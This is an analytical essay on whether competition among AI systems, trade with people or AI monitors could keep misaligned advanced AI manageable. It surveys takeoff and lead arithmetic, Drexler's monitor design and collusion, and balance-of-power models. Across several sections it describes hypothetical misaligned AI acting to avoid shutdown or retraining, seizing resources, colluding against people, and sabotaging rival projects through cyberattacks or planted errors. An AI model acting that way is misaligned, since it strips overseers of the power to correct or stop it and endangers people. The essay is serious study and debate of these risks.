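# Can competition, trade or AI monitors keep advanced AI manageable?

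## The three arguments and the risk they answer

Research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) focuses largely on alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals match what people want. Nobody yet knows how to align a very capable system reliably, and some researchers conclude that nobody should build one until that changes. Other writers, including economists, legal scholars and a science-fiction novelist, think people could live alongside advanced AI even if it were misaligned. Some expect rival AI systems to hold each other in check, some expect AI to gain more from trading with people than from fighting them, and some propose using AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

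### Misalignment and loss of control

Developers train modern AI systems by reinforcing some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing goals into them directly, so a finished system may have learned something different from what they meant to teach. According to *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, developers can only grow and shape such systems and hope that the shaping holds. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein expect misalignment by default. Their 2024 draft of the article points out that nobody can yet specify the desired goals, reliably train a capable system to pursue them, or inspect a finished system to find out what it will pursue after release. A misaligned system might ruthlessly maximise profit, but they think its goals would more probably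 be inscrutable, left over from an attempt to teach it something else.

We can describe an AI system's "goals" without assuming it has a mind. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) infers a system's preferences from what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of winning.

A strange goal becomes dangerous when the system pursuing it is capable enough. More resources help with almost any open-ended goal, and people hold resources. People can also switch a system off, which would end its progress towards its goal. So a system with no hostility to people may still act to take control away from them. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, replace or shut down the system. As long as the system is weaker than they are, they can repair a mistake in its training after the fact.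 They may not get the chance with superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. Around 1951, Alan Turing wrote that he expected machines to take control. Salib and Goldstein cite a survey of thousands of AI researchers that put the probability of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, through loss of control over future AI, at 19%. The survey measured opinion about an event with no precedent, so it is weak evidence of the true risk, though fairly good evidence that the worry is common in the field.

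The damage a single misaligned AI system can do depends on what other systems exist. In a unipolar world, one system, or the group that runs it, holds decisive power, while in a multipolar world several systems or groups hold comparable power. In a January 2026 essay, the blogger Beren argues that alignment has to succeed at the first attempt in a unipolar world, and that property means little there because people keep what they own only at the dominant system's whim. A multipolar world leaves room to learn from one bad system before building the next, and the other systems may be able to contain a rogue, much as societies contain criminals. But Beren also warns that competition may favour systems that devote nothing to human welfare, so a population of AI systems that starts out aligned may not stay aligned.

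### Competition, trade and monitors

The novelist David Brin made the case for competition in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). Brin argues that only one method has ever restrained powerful people, which is to make them compete under rules, in arenas such as markets, courts, science and elections. Brin expects that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, and proposes that people reward them for exposing one another, for instance with extra memory or processing power. This requires each system to be a distinct individual that others can hold to account, so Brin wants each to have a registered identity tied to specific hardware, and wants customers to refuse to deal with any system that lacks one. The systems must also be roughly equal in strength. The scheme's appeal is that the AI monitors would improve along with the systems they monitor,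 even after human regulators can no longer keep up. Brin does not claim to know that it will work. In January 2026 Brin was still calling for enough different types of AI that they could check on each other.

Robin Hanson, an economist, reaches a similar conclusion with a proposal that requires building much less. His forecast in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) is a kind of "lawful capitalism" in which many organisations supply many AI systems, the best system in each field has able competitors, and customers and courts punish a supplier whose product misbehaves. Hanson argues that people mostly keep the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, so AI does not need to be kind either. He allows that a coalition of AI systems might try to seize everything, but its members would have to consider that one successful seizure makes the next one easier, and that they could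 be its victims. His earlier blog post *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) compares the future to choosing a country for one's retirement. The retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect property, under the same law that they use among themselves. The protection depends on that shared law, because robbing people would then weaken something that AI systems need for their dealings with each other. It would disappear if they could keep a separate law for people.

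Noah Smith, an economics writer and prominent proponent of the trade argument, makes two largely unrelated claims. The first is about wages. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026, argues that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI did every job better, provided that something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. The reason is comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would, even if it is worse at making everything. Smith says this outcome is possible, not guaranteed. He assumes throughout that people own the AI, and the wage claim does not address whether AI would attack its owners.

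Smith makes his claim about survival in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026). An AI that controlled the whole chain of its own production, from mines to chip factories to robots, could do without people. Smith expects that an AI advanced enough for that would also understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. His reason is that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This extrapolates from one species, whose members have always needed each other, and is much less developed than the argument about wages. In the same essay, Smith says he has become more worried since 2023, above all about a human terrorist using AI to design viruses, a danger that no bargain between people and AI would remove.

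Salib and Goldstein supply the mechanism that Smith's claim about survival lacks. They propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that a long series of ordinary exchanges (such as computing power for a cure to a disease) becomes worth more to each side than a war. Their first choice would be for the law to delay powerful AI agents until someone can make them reliably safe, but they doubt such a ban would hold worldwide, so they turn to trade. Mohseni notes that they also set aside the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from people.

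Brin's essay already contains the idea of using AI to watch AI, but the engineer Eric Drexler has worked it out as a design. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) holds that aligning a superintelligent entity is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety. It is insufficient because the people who deploy a perfectly obedient system may be careless or malicious. It is unnecessary because nobody has to package intelligence as a single entity with plans of its own. Drexler would instead divide a large task. Several models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals, people choose among the plans with advice from further competing systems, and specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Monitors, which are AI systems that examine the work or behaviour of other systems and report on it, check budgets, milestones and compliance with rules. No component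 has to be trustworthy by itself as long as the components do not collude, meaning cooperate against the people who count on them to check each other. Drexler lists conditions that would make collusion hard.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun also expects people to stay in charge, but for a different reason. According to Mohseni, who cites a 2024 interview, LeCun holds that AI will remain subservient however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. He is in effect predicting that alignment will succeed. His argument doesn't help if alignment fails, which is the situation that Brin, Hanson, Drexler, and Salib and Goldstein are trying to make safe.

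These writers all look for safety in an AI system's situation: who its rivals are, what it would lose by fighting, and who is examining its work. Mohseni, a critic of the trade argument, describes the hope behind it as one for a substitute for alignment. But few who hold that hope want to do without alignment altogether. Drexler relies on imperfect alignment in the individual systems and calls further progress on it extraordinarily important, and Hanson expects firms to keep testing how their systems behave in unusual situations. They share the more modest claim that nobody has to solve alignment first.

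### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the dispute about trade, and some of the dispute about competition, depends on a game from economics called the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties, A and B, choose at the same time whether to keep the peace or attack, with no binding agreement between them. In the original story, they are prisoners who can stay silent or testify against each other. Each cell of the table below lists A's payoff first, then B's.

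| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains from attacking, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by refraining. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by refraining. Attacking is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both attack and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had refrained. Neither has to be malicious or stupid for this to happen. Salib and Goldstein argue that people and misaligned AI would be in this position by default, since people would want to switch the AI off and the AI would do better by preventing them.

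Repetition can change the result. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* that the parties will meet again, and that each keeps the peace until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. Lasting peace is worth 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, or 3/(1 − *p*). An attacker gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Peace is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. Peace also requires that the rounds have no known end. If both parties know which round is the last, they will attack in it, which removes any reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

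The calculation above assumes that the victim of an attack survives to retaliate. Suppose instead that a surprise attack removes the victim for good, and that the winner can then produce *w* per round alone. Attacking is then the better choice unless *p* is at least 2/(5 − *w*). This threshold is one half for *w* = 1, as before, and two thirds for *w* = 2. Once *w* reaches 3, the amount that peace yields per round, no chance of future rounds short of certainty is enough. An AI that could do as well without people as with them would be in this position, so the promise of more trade would not restrain it.

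### Three meanings of "manageable"

Calling advanced AI manageable can mean that people survive it, that they are at least as well off as they were before AI, or that they keep the power to notice when things go badly and correct course. An argument may establish one of these and fail to establish another.

People can survive by bargaining with AI and still end up worse off. A bargain guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would have if bargaining failed, and Mohseni stresses that for people this may be less than they had before AI existed. As an invented example, suppose people had an income of 100 before AI and would have 40 if relations with AI broke down. If the AI offers 50, they do better to accept. Both sides prefer this deal to a breakdown and there is no violence, but people are left with half their original income.

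People can also be comfortable without having power. In the Quillette essay, Hanson grants that people might have enough wealth to live comfortably yet no longer be at the centre of running civilisation, and that many critics would find this unacceptable even if AI systems had earned their position fairly. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, thinks humanity's destiny is already mostly out of its hands, and elsewhere he separates AI that kills people from AI that leaves them "comfortably impotent". So when Hanson or Smith says that the future may turn out well, he can be right about survival, and even about living standards, without reassuring anyone who cares about control. Drexler's design aims for more human control, because people choose the plans and can revise them. Salib and Goldstein aim mainly to prevent a catastrophic war. The power to correct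 course also protects survival and comfort, because people who have it can reopen a bad bargain instead of depending on whoever supplies their comfort.

### The position in late 2026

The world of late 2026 is multipolar if we count developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all said they aim to build human-level or superhuman AI, and several developers are close to each other in capability. Smith remarked in February 2026 that no AI company seemed to have had a monopoly even for a short period. The number of AI systems in use is harder to interpret, because many of them are copies of the same model. Companies increasingly sell agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, and a developer can run a great many copies of one trained model at once. The agents that act for different customers, and sometimes against each other, are therefore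 largely copies of a few models. Copies share the original's training and may share its faults. Brin's scheme calls for distinct individuals of about equal strength, and it is not obvious that copies of one model count as distinct, although they are equally strong.

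## Whether power will stay spread over many AI systems

Rivals can restrain an AI system only if they can stop it. The argument from competition therefore fails once one system, or the group that runs it, has a decisive lead, one large enough to overpower all its rivals together. The leading developers are close to each other now, but a small lead can grow. Whether it does depends on how far behind the followers are, how fast progress compounds, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how easily methods and trained models spread.

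### The takeoff debate

Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that it would be explosive. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better machine, which could then do the same.

In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued about this for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a single project, possibly a small one, to write a program that could improve its own code, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where a small adjustment raised the average number of new fissions each fission caused from just below one to just above one, and the reaction then grew on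 its own. He thought the first project to cross the equivalent threshold might surpass the rest of the world within weeks or even hours.

Hanson drew his answer from economic history. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, yet neither put a single farm or firm in charge, because innovations leaked and innovators needed to trade. He granted that the next such change might let the economy double in weeks. But he thought a capable mind would need a great deal of knowledge, which many teams would build up piece by piece and sell to each other. So the two men disagreed less about speed than about whether the gains would stay with one team.

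In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced what is now the usual term for a lead sufficient for complete world domination, a "decisive strategic advantage". In his account, the speed of an AI's takeoff equals the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the AI, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the AI supplies most of that effort itself, the effort grows with its ability, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty grows as quickly. Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between rivals in past technology races, a few months to a few years. A takeoff lasting days would probably end before a second project began its own, one lasting decades would leave several projects at similar levels, and one lasting months or years could go either way. He also considered whether the leader would use its advantage. The United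 States did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to take over the world, but Bostrom thought a superintelligence might lack the doubts and internal divisions that restrain human governments.

Neither side of the 2008 debate described today's AI very well. Yudkowsky's fastest scenarios assumed a machine that thinks at about the speed of a computer processor. Beren points out that current models are millions of times slower than that, and that training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a developer with a lead of a few months can complete only one or two cycles before others catch up. The leading developers are also large companies with enormous data centres. But one general training method has produced ability in many fields at once, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of teams trading separately built pieces of knowledge. Beren leans weakly against a very fast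 takeoff but lists ways this view could be wrong. For instance, an AI that learned new skills continuously, as people do, would not have to wait for the next training run.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles every *D* months and the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader, the leader is always 2 to the power *L*/*D* times as capable as the follower.

| Capability doubles every | Seven-week lead | Four-month lead | One-year lead |
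|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 months | 1.7 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 month | 3 | 16 | 4,096 |

A four-month lead can grow from a modest advantage into a very large one even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose both developers double their capability every four months until they reach some threshold, and every month after that. When the leader reaches the threshold, it is twice as capable as the follower. By the time the follower gets there four months later, the leader has doubled its capability four more times and is 16 times as capable.

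The opposite happens if progress adds a fixed amount each month instead of multiplying. If a leader at 140 and a follower at 100 both gain 10 units a month, they will eventually reach 1,040 and 1,000, and the ratio between them will have shrunk from 1.4 to 1.04. Beren's condition for a runaway leader is therefore that the doubling time be much shorter than the time gap between leader and follower. He thinks the evidence points to diminishing returns, since each equal gain in a model's accuracy has required doubling the resources. But he also notes that computer hardware improved exponentially for decades without, as far as he knows, a matching exponential rise in spending and staff.

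A 16-fold difference in capability doesn't necessarily produce a 16-fold difference in power, because power also depends on chips, money, access to machinery and weapons, legal authority, and how well others have prepared. Beren observes that intelligence and power are only loosely related among people. The 16-fold figure is also hard to interpret, because test scores stop at 100% and many capability indexes use an arbitrary scale on which ratios are meaningless.

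The leader must also convert its advantage into control before the others catch up. The quickest route Beren finds is a cyberattack on the companies training rival systems, either to delete their models or to plant small errors that quietly make them worse. Attacking rival staff with a biological weapon might take weeks to months of secret preparation. Winning political power through elections takes years, and buying up the rivals' chips and researchers would, in his view, probably take longer than a few months. A lead of a few months is therefore unlikely to become decisive through politics or commerce, but it might through sabotage, depending largely on how well the rivals protect their computers. Beren thinks defenders generally have the advantage but suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at breaking in, which is a guess about a system nobody has seen. If states are behind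 the rival systems, the leader would also risk military retaliation.

### How far apart the developers are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index of capability and tracks which model is at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for 352 days. Seventeen other models led after it, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none kept the lead for 100 days. In the same data, the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic scored 161.3 and 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

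These figures are for individual models, so a lead can end when a company releases a better model of its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 consecutive days. Epoch AI also treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. If it counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would be moderately longer.

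Ratings based on human votes give a similar result. People compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes determine chess-style ratings. Stanford University's AI institute reports that in March 2026 four companies' ratings ranged from 1,481 for OpenAI to 1,503 for Anthropic (Stanford HAI, 2026). By the usual chess formula, a 22-point gap means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

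The lead was still changing hands in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 models had just set the standard when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 passed them on many tests, though Google stayed ahead on one test of business tasks (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). Later that month, a new OpenAI model ranked second on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models.

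All of these rankings leave out models that companies haven't released. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that when outside reviewers examined Anthropic in autumn 2026, it had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* dates the training of one of them, Model 3, to August and September, and a variant went on sale in November as Mythos 5.2. That delay of about two months is as long as a typical lead on the public rankings. Other developers may have similar unreleased models, so the real order could differ from the public one, and nobody outside the companies can check.

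### AI that speeds up AI research

Parity is most at risk if the leader's AI can do research that the followers' AI cannot yet do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI-driven research would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. The computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has fallen about 700-fold since then.

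A gain in efficiency affects the next gain along two paths. Past discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder to find. And better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find further algorithms. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up new discoveries by *s*% along the first path. Along the second, it raises AI capability by *c*%, and each 1% of capability speeds up discoveries by *r*%. Progress accelerates by itself if

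*s* + *r* × *c* > 1.

Discoveries then speed up by more than 1% for each 1% already gained, so the growth rate keeps rising. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* alone has been well below 1, and growth has required more and more research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for AI progress to accelerate in a self-sustaining way, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. The loop is thus at about 60% of the required strength, though they see signs that it has been getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

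A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. If each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 times the original gain. At a ratio of 1 or more, the loop sustains itself and the total has no limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and concludes that development can cross this threshold before any acceleration is visible and can also be fast without crossing it. The speed of progress is therefore not enough to tell whether the threshold has been crossed.

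The best recent evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (processing power) did not explain this, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's reservations. Allowing for all its uncertainties, METR put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most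 of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

The blogger thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump in capability and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, so only people the company gives access to them can see it clearly.

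One of Anthropic's technical reports put the speedup from AI at 1.7 times, not counting its newest internal models, while employees in informal polls thought the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. If AI did 80% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit. Its Claude models write most of its code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

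Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company maintained in November that Mythos 5.2 had not sped up its research that much. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic cannot be confident of this after METR's report. They disagree partly about which model to count, since METR's estimate refers to a newer internal model. But the threshold is not a natural boundary. In an earlier review of Anthropic's reasoning, METR (2026) objected that AI research could accelerate substantially well before AI does all of it.

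It is harder to say how long the acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which end when AI has improved the parts of the work it is good at and the other parts limit further progress. Suppose training needs two processes that each use one unit of computing. If AI eliminates the computing needed for the second but cannot improve the first, the total falls by half and then stops falling. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could have a similar effect. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times during the review and was not confident.

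METR examined only one company. If all the leading developers have sped up by the same amount, they are still the same number of months apart, but each month now brings more progress. In the table above, halving the doubling time from four months to two turns a four-month lead from a factor of 2 into a factor of 4. If Anthropic alone has sped up, the others will also fall more months behind. No published measurement shows which is happening. OpenAI is pursuing the same kind of automation and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

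### How methods and weights spread

Followers catch up partly by making their own discoveries and partly by learning the leader's. Discoveries spread when researchers publish papers or change employers. A rival can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it.

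These open-weight models give a rough measure of how quickly capability reaches everyone else. From January to May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up when the closed model is not significantly better. On a stricter test the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public, and leading companies hold back some of their best systems. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025. Stanford HAI's figures also show the gap widening, with the top closed model 3.3% ahead in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

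Leading companies have reasons to slow the spread of AI capabilities. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* notes that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish explained the deletions from METR's report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. That may well be right, and secrecy that slows followers may be prudent for safety in that respect, but it also protects the leader's advantage and so works against the parity that the competition argument needs. A leader could instead choose to slow down, but Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would simply change who leads.

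Even perfect copying of models would not give everyone equal power. If two companies have the same weights but one has ten times as many chips, the one with more chips can run about ten times as many copies.

### What counts as a separate AI

The number of AI systems in the world depends on whether we count companies, models or running copies. Hindustan Times describes an Anthropic experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days to write an operating system. That project could count as one system or more than a thousand. Counting product names can also mislead, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

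The competition argument holds only if there are parties that would resist each other, and who those parties are depends on who controls the models. While companies control their models, the companies are the parties. If a misaligned model has escaped control, the company that built it no longer decides what it does, and the number of parties depends on whether the model's copies share a goal. They do if their goal is a state of the world, such as the survival of that model or the success of some project, because it makes no difference to any copy which of them brings it about, so even a thousand copies count as one party. If each copy instead aims to finish its own task, two copies working for opposing customers could be rivals despite their identical weights. How copies treat each other in practice has to be tested by experiment.

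Copies also give little protection against hidden faults. Suppose that any newly trained model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If three developers work independently, the chance that all three models have one is 0.1%. With three copies of one model, it remains 10%. Copies are prone to correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong at once because they share a design, training or environment. Real developers fall somewhere between these cases, since they use similar methods and much of the same data. Open weights and distillation help followers keep up, but may do so by making their systems more like the leader's, and so more likely to share its flaws.

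Beren distinguishes two kinds of multipolar world. In an AI oligopoly, a few large systems compete, and we can analyse each move they make against each other. In a "fully diluted" world, there are almost countless AI systems, and the tools that economists and biologists use for whole populations work better. The frontier of late 2026 is closer to an oligopoly. A few powers are easier to sabotage all at once than thousands of independent ones. But a large population might not stay varied, because AI systems could directly exchange parts of what they have learned, including weights. Beren compares this to the way bacteria swap genes, which can quickly make a population more alike.

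## How a balance of power is meant to protect people

If power stays spread across several AI systems of similar strength, a system that tried to seize everything would have to overcome all the others, because each would defend itself. Any protection this gives people is indirect and doesn't require any of the systems to care about them. Scholars of international politics call this arrangement a balance of power, and use it to explain why would-be conquerors such as Napoleon ended up fighting most of Europe at once.

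### From a threat to a coalition

In theory, if one AI system starts to prepare a takeover, the others notice and combine against it because they would lose if it succeeded. The first system can foresee this, so it never makes the attempt, but every one of these steps can fail.

The others must notice early enough to act. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (Goldstein also co-wrote the case for AI property rights) have built a simple model of the timing. The first AI to become powerful prepares an attack as soon as it can, the second prepares a defence as soon as it can, and the attack succeeds only if the defence is not ready. The first AI ends up alone if

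attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the second AI began its rise. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 10 days for its defence will be ready on day 25, and survives. A rival seven weeks behind would be too late even if its defence took no time at all. The model leaves out bargaining. It also spares the second AI the trouble of discovering the attack, since it starts to defend itself straight away. Real rivals that waited for evidence would lose more days.

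The coalition must also be stronger than the attacker. If five systems are equal, four can oppose one, but if one holds 60% of the total power, the rest will lose even when united. We have assumed here that no system has such a decisive lead. The coalition must still form before the attacker can disable its members one at a time, so a quick attacker may win even without a decisive lead.

Each rival must also gain more from joining a defence than it spends. Suppose each of five rivals would lose 20 units in a takeover, and any one of them can lower the chance of the takeover by 20 percentage points by spending 5 units on defence. That contribution is worth 20 units to the group, but only 4 to the rival that spends the 5. Each rival therefore does better to leave the job to the others, and nobody defends. If there were only two rivals, with 50 units each at stake, a contribution would bring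 its contributor 10 units, and both would join. So a few large powers may balance more reliably than many small ones. Brin's proposal to reward AI systems for exposing each other is meant to make this work worthwhile for them. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, argues that a system that is small compared with all the others has a different motive, because it benefits from the rules that let it use their work. It would still prefer that others enforced those rules.

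Finally, deterrence only works on a system with something to lose. If an AI expects people to retrain or replace it next month, peace may be worth only 5 units to it, and a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of gaining 100 units is worth more on average.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

Even a united and well-informed coalition can fail if attack takes far fewer resources than defence. The ratio between the two is called the offence–defence balance. If defenders must use *k* units of resources to cancel each unit an attacker uses, the rest of the world can hold off any party with less than 1/(1 + *k*) of all resources. That share is one half when *k* is 1, one quarter when *k* is 3, and 1% when *k* is 99.

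When defence is that expensive, adding more independent powers makes people less safe. If each power has a 1% chance per year of launching an attack that nobody can stop, the yearly risk of at least one such attack is about 10% with ten powers and 63% with a hundred. Nuclear deterrence has had to restrain only a handful of governments. It would be much harder to deter thousands of parties, some of which might be reckless or hard to identify.

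Engineered pathogens are the standard hard case. A disease can spread by itself from a few cases, while protection has to reach everyone. Its origin may stay uncertain for a long time, which weakens any threat of retaliation. Disease also does no direct harm to AI systems. They would have good reason to stop a rival that was about to seize their chips, but if an attack killed people and left the data centres running, they would lose only what they still needed from people.

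Drexler replies that defenders can move first. The organisations that build the most capable AI will generally have more money, factories and legal freedom to operate than a hidden attacker, so they can use AI to design and install defences on a large scale before the means of attack spread. For disease, this could mean earlier detection, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production. For computers, *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose designers proved mathematically that it keeps programs separate. An intruder who breaks into one program can reach only what that program was allowed to access. Vehicles that used seL4 withstood attacks in tests by DARPA, the American military research agency.

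Critics object that an attacker needs only one weapon that works, so defenders must be ready for all of them, including those nobody has thought of yet. If defenders had an independent 95% chance of being ready for each of 20 kinds of weapon, they would be ready for all of them only 36% of the time. This calculation overstates the difficulty where one measure works against many weapons, as clean air does against most airborne diseases. A harder objection to answer is that installing defences everywhere takes years, and until then somebody has to keep the most dangerous abilities out of general circulation. Doing so depends on a few powers having a large lead over everyone else, so Drexler's defensively stable world might have to begin with much less equality than the competition argument requires.

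### Whether the weak share in the protection

A balance of power among strong parties protects those parties. The weak may benefit as allies, but they may also be bystanders to the conflict or what the strong are fighting over.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could be allies of some AI systems. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single dominant AI would then probably be misaligned, but in a large population about 10% would be on humanity's side. Even without aligned systems, they suggest, people might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do. How much an aligned 10% can achieve depends on how the other 90% is divided. If the others form two hostile blocs with 45% of the power each, the minority decides which bloc wins and can demand protection for people in return for its support. If the others agree about what to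 do with people's resources, the minority is outnumbered. Expecting about 10% of the population to be aligned also assumes that the systems are independent, not copies that share one model's flaws.

People could be harmed as bystanders even if no AI system was trying to harm them. The European balance of power kept the great powers independent through a long series of wars, many fought on the land of smaller neighbours. AI systems at war might attack power grids and networks that people depend on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could be a "civilian casualty" of such a conflict. They still tentatively prefer many systems to one if lasting conflict is rare, but they do not estimate how rare it would be.

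The colonial division of Africa is the usual example of strong powers competing to control weaker peoples. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. By 1914 European states controlled nearly all of the continent, with Ethiopia and Liberia the main exceptions. The colonial powers distrusted each other throughout. Britain and France came close to war over the upper Nile in 1898, and most of the powers were fighting each other by 1914. They balanced each other's power and observed law among themselves, but neither protected the people whose land they were dividing. This casts doubt on Hanson's hope that the law AI systems use with each other could also protect people, because the Berlin rules governed claims among the colonisers, who applied quite different rules to Africans.

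Small states in alliances have often done better. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain entered the war, partly because it had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality and partly because it did not want Germany to hold the coast opposite its own. Belgium recovered its independence, though only after four years of occupation. Rivalry among strong states also helped Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with the help of modern rifles, many of them from competing European powers, including Italy.

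Belgium was useful to Britain as an independent country, and Ethiopia had a large army of its own. Most African societies had neither advantage, and the colonisers could divide their land without upsetting the balance of power as long as each got an acceptable share. People facing several superintelligences would want one of these advantages, but much of what they own, such as land, energy and chips, is easy to divide. To divide it, the AI systems would have to collude at people's expense. The African case suggests that such a deal doesn't require much trust between the parties.

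### Mutual sabotage between states

Governments could apply the same logic to each other's AI projects while people still run them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear that the rival might use the AI to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. So it would threaten to sabotage the project, starting with secret interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Each side would expect this and hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a standoff a possible default, and notes that states have often sabotaged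 each other's military technology.

A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state attacks a rival's project before it succeeds, because afterwards may be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that objections about whether victims could identify a saboteur and strike back are therefore misplaced, since the threat of losing the project can deter whoever is running it.

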